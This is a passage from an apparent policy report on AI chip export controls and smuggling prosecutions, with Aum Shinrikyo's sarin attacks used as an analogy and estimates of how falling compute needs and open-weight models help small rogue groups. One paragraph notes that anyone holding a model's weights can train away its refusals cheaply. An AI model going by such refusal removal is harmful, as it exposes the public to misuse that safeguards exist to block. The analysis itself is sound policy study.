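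The rule affects Chinese technology companies indirectly. BIS would struggle to punish them in China, but it can make foreign data centre operators refuse to rent them chips. Cloud checks can therefore affect more than the law-abiding firms they are commonly said to bind, because a check on a law-abiding provider can also deny compute to a customer whom American courts can't reach.

It can do so only where the customer needs the provider. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that they should not escape oversight by calling their compute use internal. The November rule does little about this, although a Chinese company that builds a data centre in Thailand would still need a licence to import the chips. BIS has no supplier to threaten when a state-run cloud in China uses domestic chips or American ones already in place.

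Chips inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, because the licence requirement applies only to exports and to transfers abroad. A Chinese company could presumably still rent time on a chip in Virginia, unless other sanctions or the provider's own policy prevented it. The proposed Remote Access Security Act is aimed at that case.

The November rule is a weaker check on rogue groups than the 2024 proposal, which the government dropped. It does not cover small customers because they fall below its threshold, and it does not cover most others because of their nationality. A terrorist group that rented 500 H100s through a shell company in Brazil would be below the threshold. If it rented 2,000, the rule would still not apply unless its ownership led back to an embargoed country. The 2024 proposal might have caught the group if it had used an American provider and its false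 papers had been recognised as false.

The rule also does nothing about restricted chips that are already in China. SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, which is enough electricity for over a million H100s. A laboratory that uses those chips in China doesn't go through a foreign data centre operator that could check its identity.

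## Chip smuggling prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Restricted chips already in China got there through sellers, and American prosecutors have been charging some of those sellers since 2025. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration and put the alleged smuggling at billions of dollars. Guilty pleas or convictions have not yet established most of that amount, and an indictment requires only that a grand jury find probable cause.

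### The prosecutions

In August 2025 federal agents in Los Angeles arrested two people behind ALX Solutions, a small Californian company. Prosecutors accused them of sending Nvidia H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence. That November, prosecutors in Tampa charged four people with smuggling 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. They alleged that almost $3.9 million had come from China to pay for the scheme, and said agents had stopped two further shipments.

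The best-established case is in Houston, where Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and prosecutors charged two other men.

A much larger case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. A buyer in South-east Asia had ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the company, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

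Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The plea establishes Sun's part in the scheme but leaves the case against Liaw to a jury. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

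The indictment also casts doubt on enforcing chip rules by inspection. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China. If each server held eight chips, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Running at half speed, that many H100s would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law in under five months.

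The newest American case is the arrest on 1 October 2026 of Greg Lui, 38, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes a three-count indictment involving more than $300 million of servers. An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government, which would make him a go-between for a state buyer. No jury has heard the case.

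Other governments have brought cases too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight chips each, those 74 servers hold 592 chips. A foreign data centre would need an American licence to rent that many to Chinese customers.

EconoTimes reviewed five of the American cases, involving 14 defendants, and found guilty pleas and judgments as well as one decision that excluded key evidence. A wilful violation of American export law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, which should deter people who live in the United States far more than people who never enter it.

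### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, was under investigation when BIS issued its rule on rented chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the suspicion that some of the chips went to China.

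The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry into Megaspeed and several other companies. They suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers that the companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

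In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June BIS agents visited Megaspeed to check where its chips were, and interviewed its chief executive. According to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through that visit. By then its own police had been investigating for four months.

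EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that the Justice Department led the criminal investigation and that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The article reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

The Singaporean inquiry has not produced charges against Megaspeed either. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that the former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began.

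Singapore partly blames the United States for its slow progress. Its police sought information from Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the inquiry, but found the company's cooperation limited. They asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times afterward, but the ministry says they received little. The US government's public account does not mention this. If Singapore's account is accurate, each government held evidence the other needed.

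On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had cooperated with American inspections and took export law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count would be strong evidence, since $4.8 billion of chips should be easy to find if they are where Megaspeed says. But the law firm works for Megaspeed, and the count of 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case is a reason for someone else to check the serial numbers.

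BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List on 23 November. Anyone selling them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, is not a finding that diversion took place.

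The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia's own list bound only Nvidia, so a company it turns away can still try a reseller or a server maker. The delay was partly political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for it, and President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to make the Commerce Department decide within 30 days.

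Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to cover chips made outside the United States, where nearly all of Nvidia's chips are made. The omission raises some doubt about whether the listing works. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and that selling them to Megaspeed is now illegal. BIS is probably right, given how broadly its advanced-chip rules apply, but a court would make the final decision. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's investigation would continue (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

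### How many chips get through

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of AI chips to China "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. Estimates have to come from court papers, resale listings, and people in the trade.

In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Theirs is one of the few careful estimates. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts, or over a million H100s, is far higher, but the two are not directly comparable because SemiAnalysis counts everything that has arrived up to late 2026 and Grunewald and Fist cover one year.

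Total Chinese compute is uncertain too, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough ceiling. At the end of 2025, everyone outside the five largest American owners held about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, and China holds only part of that. A million smuggled H100s would be nearly a quarter of that ceiling, and probably a larger share of China's actual compute. However, the two numbers are most of a year apart and the world's stock has grown since, so the true share could be lower. If the median for 2024 is closer to the truth, smuggling is a useful supplement to what China buys, rents and makes for itself.

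The Super Micro orders, the Lui indictment and the Houston case total about $3 billion, even if every server in the Super Micro orders went to China. At an illustrative price of $40,000 for one chip with its share of the server, that is 75,000 chips, or about 7 percent of a million. Adding everything Megaspeed bought, as if all of it had been smuggled, brings the total to under 200,000. So either SemiAnalysis's estimate is far too high or most of the smuggling has never reached court.

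### What BIS has to work with

BIS has to police chip exports along with all other controlled American exports, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2025 financial year. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided about $235 million. Megaspeed's reported chip purchases were worth about 20 times the 2026 budget. In 2025 BIS had roughly 600 staff, and a single export control officer posted abroad covered all of South-east Asia and Australia.

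These numbers understate the total effort, because the FBI, the Justice Department and a Pentagon investigative service also work on smuggling cases. The two departments say that penalties for export violations have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. But the FBI usually gets involved after someone has noticed a suspicious order, and spotting such orders is mostly BIS's job. The November rule on rented chips will also give BIS officials many licence applications to review from data centres in five countries.

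BIS also cannot count on local police to enforce its rules. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can prosecute people for lying to a supplier or to customs. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in the purchase of servers. Those offences carry up to 20 years in prison each. A trader who told Singapore's authorities the truth about sending American chips to China would apparently have broken no law there.

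### Ordinary sellers and well-financed traders

The controls work on companies like Nvidia. Within about a month of investigators asking for its records, Nvidia dropped Megaspeed, a customer worth billions of dollars, without a court order or blacklisting. Nvidia has a share price, American executives and many other customers, so Megaspeed's orders weren't worth risking a criminal case. A large server maker like Super Micro is in much the same position, which is why prosecutors describe individuals working around its compliance team. This is consistent with the idea that law-abiding firms are the easiest actors to bind.

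Traders are different because China's demand is so large. Its technology companies will buy almost any number of Nvidia chips, so a trader can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for a single order and needs to succeed for only a year or two. Enforcement is also slow. Hao Global's exports ran for about seven months, and Commerce began looking at Megaspeed two years before BIS listed it. A conviction punishes the trader but doesn't recover chips that have already reached China, where they stay useful for years.

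The controls force Chinese buyers to pay middlemen, do without Nvidia's support, and risk having agents seize shipments they have paid for. Hao Global's customers lost some of their shipments that way. The prospect of a 20-year sentence may also have deterred many would-be smugglers. But the prosecutions show that export controls alone cannot keep tens of thousands of chips from a buyer with a country's resources. The rule on rented chips may make smuggling even more attractive, since it closes off a legal alternative.

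### Checking where chips are

BIS now learns where a chip has gone by sending someone to look or by asking the company that bought it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have some way of verifying their location. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

The signals use the speed of light to show the maximum distance to a chip. A server at a known address sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. All of mainland China is further away than that. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away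 than it is, but not nearer.

A chip that doesn't respond is harder to interpret, because it could be in Shenzhen, broken or sitting in a crate. CSET therefore recommends combining signals with physical inspections of suspicious cases. It judges that the cost of such a system would be feasible though not trivial, and that the system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the shortcomings are serious and have had too little attention. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, however often the chip changes hands. This matters a great deal for go-betweens, whose business is transferring ownership. CSET would also have an independent third party run the servers, since a chip designer has an interest in not finding its own customers at fault.

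The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

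By late November 2026 the Chip Security Act was on course to join the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, with support from OpenAI and other developers. The text may be weaker than its supporters would like. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader without legal training, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It lists "periodic" inspections as one option but does not provide for surprise visits. Rehman objects that a company with notice of a visit can move things around before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors value short notice. The objection is sound, and it is hardly theoretical after the Super Micro indictment. The bill would also do nothing about chips that reached China before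 it took effect.

Informants could expose smuggling that machines and inspectors miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that their information brings in. A $100 million fine would earn an informant $10 million to $30 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager or an accountant who knows where the servers went. The scheme would cost little for an agency with one officer in a region, because the fines would fund the rewards. But the bill was not among the chip bills reported in November as heading for the defence act, which were the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

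## Aum Shinrikyo and controls on chemical supplies

Export controls apply when goods leave a country, so chip smugglers put most of their effort into getting shipments abroad. The controls don't apply to a private group that buys and uses the goods in the country where they are sold. Nobody has documented such a group trying to build dangerous AI. The best evidence on how supply controls affect such groups comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that killed people with nerve agents in 1994 and 1995.

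### The sect and its attacks

Shoko Asahara, a legally blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987. He predicted a world war that would begin between Japan and the United States, and taught that only his followers would be saved. A few months after the subway attack, American congressional staff interviewed former members and Japanese officials for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). They estimated that Aum had 40,000 to 60,000 members, more of them in Russia than in Japan, and over $1 billion in assets. The membership figure is uncertain because the Japanese government had not publicly confirmed it.

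Followers who wanted to advance had to give Aum everything they owned, including their homes. Aum also ran noodle shops, a fitness club and a computer retailer, and sold Asahara's bathwater for $20 a bottle. One town apparently paid the group $9.2 million to leave.

The sect organized itself into ministries, like the Japanese government. Its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. The chief scientist, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, reportedly joined because Aum's research facilities were better than his university's. Most followers knew nothing about the weapons, which Asahara and his inner circle handled.

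On 27 June 1994, Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to attack three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, counts eight dead and about 140 injured, using criminal trial records. The attack put one judge in hospital, and the court postponed its ruling indefinitely.

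On 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the government district. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The injury figure is the number of people who received victims' benefits. *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026) puts the death toll at 14.

Asahara had hoped for far worse, and the Senate staff thought the cult's leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study that draws on insiders' accounts, examines the difficulties that held the weapons programmes back. The cult's money and scientists were evidently not enough for quick success, and few groups will ever have as much of either.

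### Controls that stopped at the border

Governments already had two international tools against chemical weapons. In 1985 the United States and 15 other countries formed the Australia Group, an informal forum whose members agree to control exports of chemicals that could be used to make such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty banning the weapons altogether, opened for signature in January 1993. Japan signed it, but it did not enter into force until April 1997, two years after the subway attack.

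Both tools were designed mainly with states in mind. An export control can keep a government from buying abroad what its own industry can't supply. Aum was in Japan, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries. According to the Senate subcommittee, from the spring of 1993 it bought what it needed through its own chemical company. Export controls did not apply to Japanese suppliers' sales to that company, which looked like any other firm in the trade.

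Chemicals used to make nerve agents also go into plastics and food processing, as a witness told the U.S. Congress in 1996, so governments could not simply have banned their sale. To control them, a government has to look at who is buying them and why, and in 1993 Japan had no system for doing that with the chemicals Aum bought.

We can learn little from Aum about whether a group can evade a working supply control, because it never had to evade one. Aum used a front company, as chip traders do, but it only had to hide who owned the company, whereas a trader who ships servers to China has to hide where the servers are going.

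### Eight months between the evidence and the raid

Within a month of the Matsumoto attack, the Nagano prefectural police traced purchases of raw materials to a company that Aum owned, as Schreiber recounts. In early October a detective posing as a hiker collected soil near one of the sect's sites, and by mid-November government chemists had found sarin residue in it. A national newspaper reported the finding on its front page on 1 January 1995. The police raided the sect on 22 March, two days after the subway attack and nearly eight months after they had linked it to the purchases.

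Aum's legal status explains part of the delay. The Tokyo government had recognised it as a religious corporation in August 1989. Japanese law barred officials from investigating the religious activities of such groups, and the Senate staff heard that in practice this covered almost everything the groups did. Police could still investigate crimes, but they were reluctant to confront a religion. The sect also sued its critics, filing more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of gaining recognition. In November 1989, members murdered a lawyer who represented its opponents, his wife and their baby son, and the case was still unsolved at the time of the subway attack.

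The Senate staff learned that Aum members in the armed forces had warned the sect of a coming police raid, and concluded that this warning prompted the subway attack. They say the police had planned the raid for 20 March, the day of the attack, but a magazine published that week expected it by early May. Schreiber also thinks Aum struck first because it knew the police were coming.

The journalist David Kaplan, whom Schreiber quotes, says the authorities "failed at almost every turn", which is harsh but mostly fair. Preparing simultaneous searches of a large, violent sect was hard, and an earthquake devastated the Kobe area in January 1995. But the police had the purchase records in the summer of 1994, when a search might have found the weapons programme before the sect used its weapons again.

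CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), on the first edition of the Danzig study, calls the pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax" but reports that occasional police action, or the expectation of it, disrupted Aum's weapons programmes. Rogue groups can have something to lose. Aum had land, bank accounts and buildings full of equipment, and it could not easily move or hide them all. A cell of five people in a rented flat would have less to protect and would be harder to find.

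Foreign governments noticed even less. Aum operated in seven countries, including the United States, where it tried to buy sensitive technology. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen".

### Japan's new law and the duty on states

Japan promulgated a new chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the subway attack. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, English text from Japanese Law Translation) bans the manufacture of chemical weapons. It controls the manufacture of one class of chemicals, requires companies to notify the government when they make those in another, and provides for international inspections and criminal penalties. The law put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in Japan (Kuroda 1997, *Law on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). Japan would have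 needed such a law even without the attack, so the attack may only have sped it up.

Another new law specifically banned making, possessing or using sarin. Japan also loosened the rules that had kept the police away from religious organisations.

The Convention deals with private groups indirectly, by requiring each member state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check sites that governments declare and do not search for sects. The OPCW says states must ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes, and it cites terrorism as one reason national laws now matter more. The reporting and inspection rules cover every entity under a member's jurisdiction, as the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) explain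 for American companies. The UN Security Council later placed a similar duty on all states in Resolution 1540, which also covers nuclear and biological weapons.

A front company like Aum's would presumably have lied in its declarations or filed none. The law would still have helped, because hiding a controlled activity is itself an offence, and police who find such an offence don't have to prove a murder plot before they search a building. In the summer of 1994 that might have given hesitant Japanese officers a reason to act, although they would still have been reluctant to confront a religion.

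It is hard to tell how much the new controls have achieved. After 1995 several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed those forecasts about 25 years later. No private group has since injured as many people with a chemical weapon as Aum did in Tokyo. The Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, but it held whole cities then and resembled a government more than a sect. Tighter supply may explain the lack of comparable attacks, or perhaps hardly anyone has tried.

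A group's skill may matter as much as its access to materials. Richard Danzig, who led the CNAS study, said at its launch that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, which take more hands-on laboratory experience. Aum's biological attacks failed. Supply controls help most when a group has the skills and lacks only the materials, and Aum's chemists were close to that point by 1993.

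### AI chips and chemicals

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than the chemicals Aum bought. Many companies around the world make common industrial chemicals, but a government could record every large chip sale by dealing only with Nvidia, a few rivals and the companies that build servers around their chips.

Chips are also expensive. At the illustrative price of $40,000 for one chip with its share of a server, a thousand cost $40 million, which most terrorist cells could not afford. For Aum it would have been about 4 percent of its assets. Japanese press reports cited by the Senate subcommittee say the sect's computer company paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years for computers and parts. The same sum would buy about 7,500 chips today, roughly ten times the level at which the American rule on rented chips applies. Large hardware orders from a computer retailer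 also do not look suspicious.

Chips are harder to police because the legal market is so large. Buyers already hold millions of AI chips, and an order for a thousand is now routine. Unlike chemicals, which are used up, a chip works for years and its owner can resell it or rent it out, so a check on the first buyer shows little about who is using the chip two years later. Chemical suppliers have a partial solution. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study of chemicals that bomb-makers use, notes that companies can track an order electronically from purchase to delivery and that these records may help them spot suspicious movements. The same approach would suit chips, which can also send signals that help to locate them, but it would have to cover resales too.

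A more serious problem is that the United States controls chips much as the Australia Group controlled chemicals in 1993, by restricting exports. An American company can buy a thousand H100s from an American seller without a licence or a check on the company's owners, unless the seller has reason to think the chips will go to a forbidden user abroad. A sect with a company in Texas could therefore buy chips today as easily as Aum bought chemicals in Japan. The know-your-customer proposal of 2024 would not have changed this, because it covered only foreign customers of cloud providers.

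Congress could close this gap by requiring sellers to report large domestic hardware sales and identify the buyers' real owners, much as Japan's law requires notification for some chemicals. This would mostly affect harmless buyers such as hospitals and start-ups, but a high enough threshold would keep the burden light, since a company spending $40 million on hardware can handle the paperwork.

Reports of suspicious orders would also have to go to someone able to act on them. A police officer told that a company has bought unusual amounts of a nerve agent ingredient knows what crime to suspect, but training a large AI model is legal in the United States, so an officer told about an order for a thousand chips would have no obvious offence to investigate. Japanese police were in a similar position in 1994, before Japan had a law specifically against sarin. Even a good reporting system would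 help only if dangerous work took enough chips for the order to stand out.

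## Small groups, falling computing needs and downloadable models

The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls every year because developers keep finding better training methods and data. A new model can match one from two years ago with far less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. It limits how long any control on chip sales can work against a small group, because in a few years the group may need only a small fraction of an order that would look suspicious today.

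### How fast the need falls

In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from post-training, when they teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

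Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, now puts the fall at about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

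The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher, lead author of the draft treaty on superintelligence. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher plotted the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of sixteenfold a year, or almost sixtyfold on a weighted average. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year.

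The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is fragile. A critic commenting under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. But the critic accepted that threefold was too low, and forecast that by September 2026 a developer could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from 2025, with about a thirteenth of its compute.

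These estimates are uncertain because few developers disclose how much compute they use and because models soon become too capable for the tests researchers use to compare them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), published in late October, finds that existing estimates still differ by a factor of about ten.

### What sixteen chips can do

Take a group that owns sixteen H100s, the number above which the draft treaty would require registration. At the illustrative price of $40,000 a chip, they cost $640,000. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the group keeps them 40 percent busy for a year, which has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, they perform:

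16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, the level of the European threshold. That is 50 times what the group can compute in a year. If the need falls by a factor *g* each year, the group has to wait log(50) ÷ log(*g*) years before a one-year run is enough. If *g* is 3, the wait is about three and a half years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Wait if the need is 10^25 FLOP today | Wait if it is 10^26 FLOP today |
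|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 5.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, Scher's forecast | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

The run then takes another year. Waiting longer also makes the hardware cheaper. If computing needs fall threefold a year, one H100 could do the run two and a half years after sixteen could, and no government is likely to track every sale of a single chip.

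A richer group would have less reason to wait for computing needs to fall. If those needs fall threefold a year, buying ten times as many chips, for $6.4 million, would save it about two years. Aum Shinrikyo's computer spending would buy about 7,500 H100s today, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in under six weeks. Falling computing needs therefore matter most for groups with modest budgets, and a control on chip sales has to catch the purchase itself to stop a group as rich as Aum.

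### What the example takes for granted

The 10^25 FLOP figure is an assumption. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a model that could, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon, and the amount probably varies by danger. If the figure is off by a factor of ten, the wait changes by about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

The example also assumes that small training runs benefit from algorithmic progress as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing important innovations from training runs one at a time. At small scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, even after adding other innovations from the literature, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the gain came from the transformer,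 the design behind today's language models, which helps more as the training run grows.

If that pattern holds, a group with sixteen chips gains less each year than a large company does. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and sixteen H100s perform 200,000 times that in a year. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 10^23 FLOP, a step Ho calls heroic. The extrapolation implies that computing needs fall 2.23-fold a year, so the group would wait almost five years.

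*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea further with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them. In this model, capabilities at a fixed amount of compute eventually stop improving, so a group that never bought more chips would face a limit on what it could train, however long it waited. Real progress is probably somewhere between this model and a steady threefold fall in computing needs.

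Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress becomes self-accelerating without extra compute or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress, which also drives the sixteen-chip example, accounts for more of the uncertainty about that outcome than all the other inputs combined. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute would hold back progress, which is the effect that matters most for a group with few chips.

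The group also has to be able to use the improvements. The estimates track the most efficient developers, who employ specialists and spend heavily on data. Ho thinks better data, rather than better algorithms, explains most of the recent gains. A terrorist cell would have to find that data or make its own.

One way to make a capable small model is distillation, which trains it on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 percent of the compute. Part of the measured progress in reducing computing needs therefore depends on someone else first completing a much larger training run. A developer that keeps the stronger model on its own servers has some control over distillation, because a group can reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer loses that control if it publishes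 the parameters.

### Models that anyone can download

Training limits apply to whoever trains a model. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, a group that could never have afforded to train it can download it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The largest open models have about one terabyte of parameters, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. A group that would have to wait years to train such a model could therefore run one now.

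The group could also alter the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the parameters can weaken those refusals with further training. This takes far less compute than building the model did. Safeguards that work on a company's servers, such as monitoring users and closing accounts, do not apply when the model runs on someone else's machine.

In late 2026 a group could choose among Mistral's Large 4, Amazon's Ergo and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, a much shorter delay than most of those in the table, and the group needs no special skill in training models to benefit from them. If a closed model became able to help novices make a nerve agent, an open model with the same ability might follow before governments had decided how to respond to the first.

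Open release also has benefits. University researchers can study the models, small companies can build on them without depending on a rival, and users can keep private data on their own computers. Banning all open-weight models would therefore do a lot of damage, which is a reason to judge each release by what the particular model can do.

### Export controls on model weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model parameters, or weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding explained that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The control would also have covered some models trained abroad on chips made with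 American technology.

The classification for weights formally remained after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, in its rule on rented chips, as Morrison Foerster notes. The removal made little practical difference to rogue groups, because the control had never applied to the models they could download. It targeted transfers of closed models to foreign companies and governments.

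The Commerce Department can still act against a particular model, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's newest models in June. That worked because Anthropic kept the models on its own servers and could switch them off. Officials could give the same order to a developer about to publish a model's weights, but an order issued after publication could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

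China's draft export controls on AI technology also exempt open-source releases, so neither Chinese nor American export rules would stop a group from downloading a published model. Some of the most capable open models are Chinese, so groups would still have many models to download if the United States restricted American developers.

### How governments could lose control

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines whether governments could still impose such a halt if they later decided they needed one. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make a halt harder to impose and rates how easily a government could undo each.

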